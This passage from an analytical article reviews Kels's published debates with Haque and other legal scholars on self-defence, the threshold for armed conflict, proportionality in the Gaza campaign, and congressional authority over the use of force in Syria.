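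Kels objects that the theory mixes *jus ad bellum* with *jus in bello*. The law of war binds both sides equally, whoever is in the right, which is why it can protect captured soldiers on both sides from prosecution. If the rules for a strike came from the attacker's right of self-defence, they would depend on who had the better cause, and each side usually thinks it does. A state could avoid the objection by relying on self-defence only for the decision to strike and following the law of war when it carries out the attack. It would then have to say whether that law binds it or it is following the rules by choice, which again raises the question of whether an armed conflict exists.

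### Self-defence as an explanation

Kels repeated this criticism in July 2014, in his Opinio Juris reply to two Australian air force officers, Ian Henderson and Bryan Cavanagh. They had argued that self-defence is not part of the law of war, and Kels agreed. A soldier who lawfully kills an enemy in battle may get a medal, and does not need the excuse that a plea of self-defence offers.

Kels thought that self-defence helps to explain why the law of war makes sense. He drew on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that soldiers are legitimate targets because they are able to injure others, and on the legal philosopher Paul Kahn, who describes a soldier's right to kill as self-defence between people who put each other at risk. An enemy soldier taking a bath threatens nobody, but he will once he has dressed. Kels found the idea useful for teaching why troops may shoot a paratrooper, who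 is coming down to fight, but not an airman parachuting from a stricken plane to escape.

Henderson answered that a legal adviser should identify the limits of the law and leave moral decisions to the commander. Kels agreed with this for advice given during operations but said that judge advocates also train troops, who need more than a list of rules.

The explanation does not easily fit drones, which Kels had spent years defending. A drone operator on another continent can kill enemy soldiers at almost no risk from them. Kels concedes that the law of war does not require equal risk, so the strike remains lawful, but mutual danger no longer explains why. A reader raised a different problem, which comes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. If a soldier's right to kill rests on self-defence, soldiers who fight for an aggressor would seem to have no such right, just as a burglar cannot plead self-defence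 against a householder. That would destroy the equality between soldiers that Kels wants to preserve.

### Haque's proposal

In a 2016 post on Just Security, Adil Haque proposed a different way to bring such strikes under the law of war. He would drop the intensity requirement of the *Tadić* test and keep only the organisation requirement. The law of war would then apply to any military operation, including a first strike, by or against an armed group able to sustain such operations. A similar rule already governs fighting between states, where the capture of a single soldier can start an armed conflict.

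The hypothetical bombing adapts one of Haque's examples. Under the usual test, a single strike does not create an armed conflict, so the reckless killing of the nine neighbours is not a war crime. It violates human rights law, but some governments deny that this law restrains their forces abroad. Haque found this result intolerable. In his view, the law of war applies from the first bomb, and the crew's failure to take precautions violates it.

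Jonathan Horowitz objected in Just Security's *Laws of War* that the proposal was a Trojan horse. The law of war forbids torture and attacks on civilians, but it has looser rules on killing and detention. A government that invoked it after a minor skirmish might claim that it could shoot members of the armed group on sight and knowingly kill bystanders, as long as the number was not excessive. Horowitz imagined this happening in the United States, between the police and a militia training for unrest after the 2016 election. The militia's sleeping leader, whom the police should have arrested, would become a lawful target. Horowitz granted that the change would have one clear benefit, because the law of war binds armed groups and human rights law often does not.

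Deborah Pearlstein, another law professor, made a related point in *The NIAC Threshold* (Opinio Juris, 2016), where NIAC stands for non-international armed conflict. She says the law of war "lifts a prohibition" that otherwise applies to states, rather than giving them a power to kill. In a later essay, she questioned whether applying the law of war as widely as possible always protects people best, given how much human rights law has developed.

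Kevin Heller thought the existing law plainly required intensity. In *First Strikes & NIAC* (Opinio Juris, 2016), he pointed to Additional Protocol II, which 168 states had ratified and which excludes "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". A single strike that meets no response fits that description. Haque had argued that the law of war should cover all military operations because its purpose is to protect people from them. Heller replied that its purpose is to protect people from military operations *in armed conflict*, and that this purpose cannot be used to decide when an armed conflict exists. He added that Haque's reasoning would also remove the organisation requirement, because bombing a disorganised gang endangers its neighbours just as much as bombing an organised group does. In his reply, *Second Thoughts on First Strikes* (2016), Haque noted that he had mostly been discussing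 Common Article 3 and customary law, not the protocol.

Haque replied to Horowitz in *Human Rights in Armed Conflict, Part II* that the law of war never authorises anyone to kill. The law of war applies equally to both sides. It does not authorise rebels to kill soldiers, because the government may put them on trial for it, so it cannot authorise soldiers to kill rebels either. Soldiers must get that authority from their own country's law. Human rights law also continues to apply. In the hypothetical, killing the leader does not break the law of war, but it breaks human rights law because the police could have arrested him. The United States cannot avoid that result by starting a conflict.

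Marty Lederman, a former Justice Department lawyer, suggested a simpler solution in a comment on Heller's post. The Pentagon's existing policy could become a legal duty for every army that uses force abroad, but the duty would cover only the law of war's restrictions. The crew would then have to check for neighbours, and nobody could claim that the leader had become a lawful target.

### Kels's exchange with Haque

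Kels joined the debate on 2 December 2016 with *Contextualizing the Debate on First Strikes*. He thought Haque's proposal would largely eliminate naked self-defence, since a strike on an organised group would automatically trigger the law of war. He agreed with Heller about the existing law, and with Horowitz that the proposal would cause wartime rules on targeting and detention to apply. Even so, he preferred the proposal to raising the threshold for wars between states, because some workable regulation of violence seemed better than none.

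He mainly disputed Haque's claim that the law of war only prohibits conduct. He asked whether a speed limit of 75 miles per hour doesn't also give drivers some sort of permission to do 70. He wrote that the law of war "does privilege and immunize certain conduct that would otherwise be illegal", and that soldiers need its code to know when they may kill with honour. If human rights law required soldiers to capture enemies whenever they safely could, he argued, they would lose the clear rule that an enemy fighter is a target.

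If the law of war applied, Kels would treat the sleeping leader as a lawful target and object only to the carelessness about his neighbours. But he accepts that one strike does not meet the present test for an armed conflict, and he also rejects naked self-defence. That leaves human rights law as the obvious candidate to govern the strike, though he does not say in the exchange whether it binds American forces abroad.

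This position is hard to reconcile with his 2012 Harvard article, in which Kels insisted that the law of war does not "enable hostilities". In 2016 he criticised Haque for describing it as "solely constraining, and never enabling". Kels may have meant in 2012 only that the law of war does not authorise a government to start a war, and in 2016 that it authorises soldiers to fight one. But if it authorises soldiers to kill, human rights lawyers had good reason to worry about where it applied.

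Haque replied in Just Security's *The Laws of War* that Kels's view was "both false and dangerous". A speed limit does not permit anyone to drive at 70 while drunk or without a licence. Likewise, a soldier who obeys the law of war but breaks stricter rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire, can face a court-martial. Haque said that immunity only stops an enemy state from prosecuting captured soldiers under its own criminal law. A general who plans an aggressive war may have that immunity and still be guilty of the international crime of aggression.

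Kels answered later that month in a *Letter to the Editor* to Just Security. He wrote that rules of engagement are orders that reflect policy and strategy as well as law. Troops must obey them because a commander issued them, so they are not evidence that a second body of law governs the battlefield. Haque replied in *A Right to Fight?* that if a state can bind its soldiers through orders, it can also bind them by ratifying a human rights treaty. This is a strong reply to the claim that the law of war must stand alone, but it leaves open whether states meant their treaties to have that effect.

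In the letter, Kels also compares war to ice hockey. Players may slam each other into the boards, which would be assault on the street, but they may not hit each other with their sticks. Kels thinks human rights law could not govern a battle, just as outside rules could not govern the routine violence of a hockey match. Haque pointed out that ordinary criminal law does apply on the rink and allows the violence because the players consent to it. The comparison is weaker still because many soldiers in history, perhaps most, were conscripts rather than volunteers, as Kels notes in the same letter.

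In a second *Letter to the Editor*, probably from 2017, Kels conceded that consent mattered but cited two court cases, about American football and hockey, in which judges had also considered the customs of the game. He said his main concern was that Haque presented a proposal for changing the law as a description of it. States and scholars have long understood the law of war to allow attacks on enemy combatants at any time. Kels also asked why, if the law of war only added protections, anyone would not want it to apply everywhere and always.

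Haque's one good practical point was that armies already order troops to capture enemies when they safely can. But a commander can adapt an order to each mission, whereas a general legal duty could expose a private to a charge of unlawful killing for misjudging, in a few seconds, whether a capture was safe.

More recent writing partly supports each of them. *Book Symposium* (2026), on the blog Armed Groups and International Law, argues that a non-international armed conflict does not displace human rights law but does change its limits on lethal force and detention. Derejko (2026), in *Armed Violence and International Law*, says the threshold is still contested. He adds that states once routinely denied that such conflicts existed but now increasingly do the opposite. This change strengthens Horowitz's warning.

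### Proportionality in self-defence

Kels and Haque disagreed again in November 2023, a month after Hamas attacked Israel. In *Enough* (Just Security, 2023), Haque argued that even if Israel had a right of self-defence, its campaign in Gaza was disproportionate as a whole, and that Israel therefore had a legal duty either to accept a ceasefire or to narrow its aims drastically and change its tactics.

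A campaign might consist of a thousand air strikes, each of which destroys a valuable target and kills a few civilians. Even if every strike satisfied the law of war's rule of proportionality, Haque would add up the deaths and ask whether the campaign's defensive benefit outweighed them. In *The Problem of Proportionality*, Kels replied that existing law contains no such calculation. He thinks proportionality in *jus ad bellum* exists to stop states from using self-defence as a cover for conquest, and that the protection of civilians belongs almost entirely to the law of war. As in his argument about naked self-defence, he accused Haque of moving a concept from one body of law to the other. He added that no state under severe attack would accept Haque's rule, and estimated that, relative to population, the Hamas attack was equivalent to about fifteen 9/11s.

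Haque replied the same day in *Proportionality in Self-Defense* (Just Security, 2023). He argued that customary law depends on what states do and say, and that several dozen states had condemned earlier Israeli campaigns in Lebanon and Gaza as disproportionate because of the total harm to civilians. Kels had not discussed these condemnations. He had relied largely on the Pentagon's law of war manual, which gives the view of one department of one government and, as Haque noted, itself describes proportionality as a "weighing".

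This evidence weakens Kels's claim that Haque was merely proposing new law, but it doesn't settle the matter. A diplomat who calls a campaign disproportionate may be making a political criticism, or may mean that the force went beyond what defence required. *There is Nothing Left*, a later law article on the Gaza campaign, agrees with Kels that removing Hamas from power and eliminating its military capabilities was a legitimate aim. But it treats the legitimacy of the aim as the first of three steps, and goes on to examine the foreseeable effects of the means needed to achieve it.

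Kels's Lawfire post of the same month, subtitled *In Defense of Self-Defense*, covers the same subject. The blog introduced him as a new contributor whose scholarship its host had long admired.

### Congress and the decision to fight

A president may lack the constitutional authority to start a war even if the war complies with international law. Kels wrote about this problem on 2 September 2013 in a post for Opinio Juris's *Syria Insta-Symposium*. President Obama had prepared to bomb Syria over its use of chemical weapons, then announced that he would first ask Congress. The law professor Peter Spiro called this decision a "constitutional surrender". Lederman, in his own post for the symposium, considered the charge serious enough to need an answer.

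Kels thought Obama had set a much narrower precedent. No American lives were immediately at stake, there was no plausible claim of self-defence, and neither the UN Security Council nor NATO had backed the operation. In those circumstances, a president was in a stronger position with a vote from Congress. Kels also expected legislators who had voted for a war to be more helpful if it went badly.

Obama still claimed he could act alone. Kels traced the claim to the Justice Department's opinion on Libya, which had treated the low risk to American troops as one reason the operation was not a "war" in the constitutional sense. He objected that nobody can predict the risk. No Americans died as a result of the Libya campaign until attackers overran the US consulate the following year. He also thought the argument proved that critics were right to say drones make war too easy. He wrote that advanced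 weapons "do not alter the legal requirements" for fighting wars.

According to Balkinization's *That Syria War Power Debate Continued* (2017), the Justice Department under Obama held that a president may use force without Congress's approval if an important national interest is at stake and the operation is too limited to count as war. It relied partly on what presidents had done since 1945, beginning with Harry Truman's decision to fight in Korea without asking Congress. The department thinks such cases help show what the Constitution allows, but Kels sees them as evidence that Congress has neglected its duty. He warned that if only a "full-scale" war needs a vote, little remains of Congress's power.

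Congress never voted on Obama's request. American aircraft were bombing the Islamic State in Syria by 2014, and a planned ground force of "fewer than 50" grew to 2,000. In early 2019, after President Trump announced that he would bring troops home, the Senate voted 70–26 to warn against a "precipitous withdrawal" from Syria and Afghanistan. To win votes from both parties, the measure's sponsors added a clause stating that it did not authorise the use of force.

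In *Congress May Make It Impossible to End a War*, published by Defense One that February, Kels argued that senators who wanted the troops to stay should vote to authorise the mission, because otherwise a president could start a war without Congress but not end one. He took no firm view on whether withdrawal was wise, but objected to the Senate opposing the end of a mission it had never approved.

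The op-ed warns about "tying the President's hands", but a measure it calls "nonbinding" cannot do that. The complaint better fits the "related efforts to restrict troop withdrawals" that Kels mentions but does not describe. A senator could also reasonably believe both that the deployment lacked proper authority and that a hasty exit would let the Islamic State recover.

A vote would not necessarily make Congress more responsible, either. Congress authorised the war in Afghanistan, and Kels himself says that law was nearly two decades old by 2019. An authorisation with an expiry date would have forced later Congresses to vote again, but Kels does not propose one.
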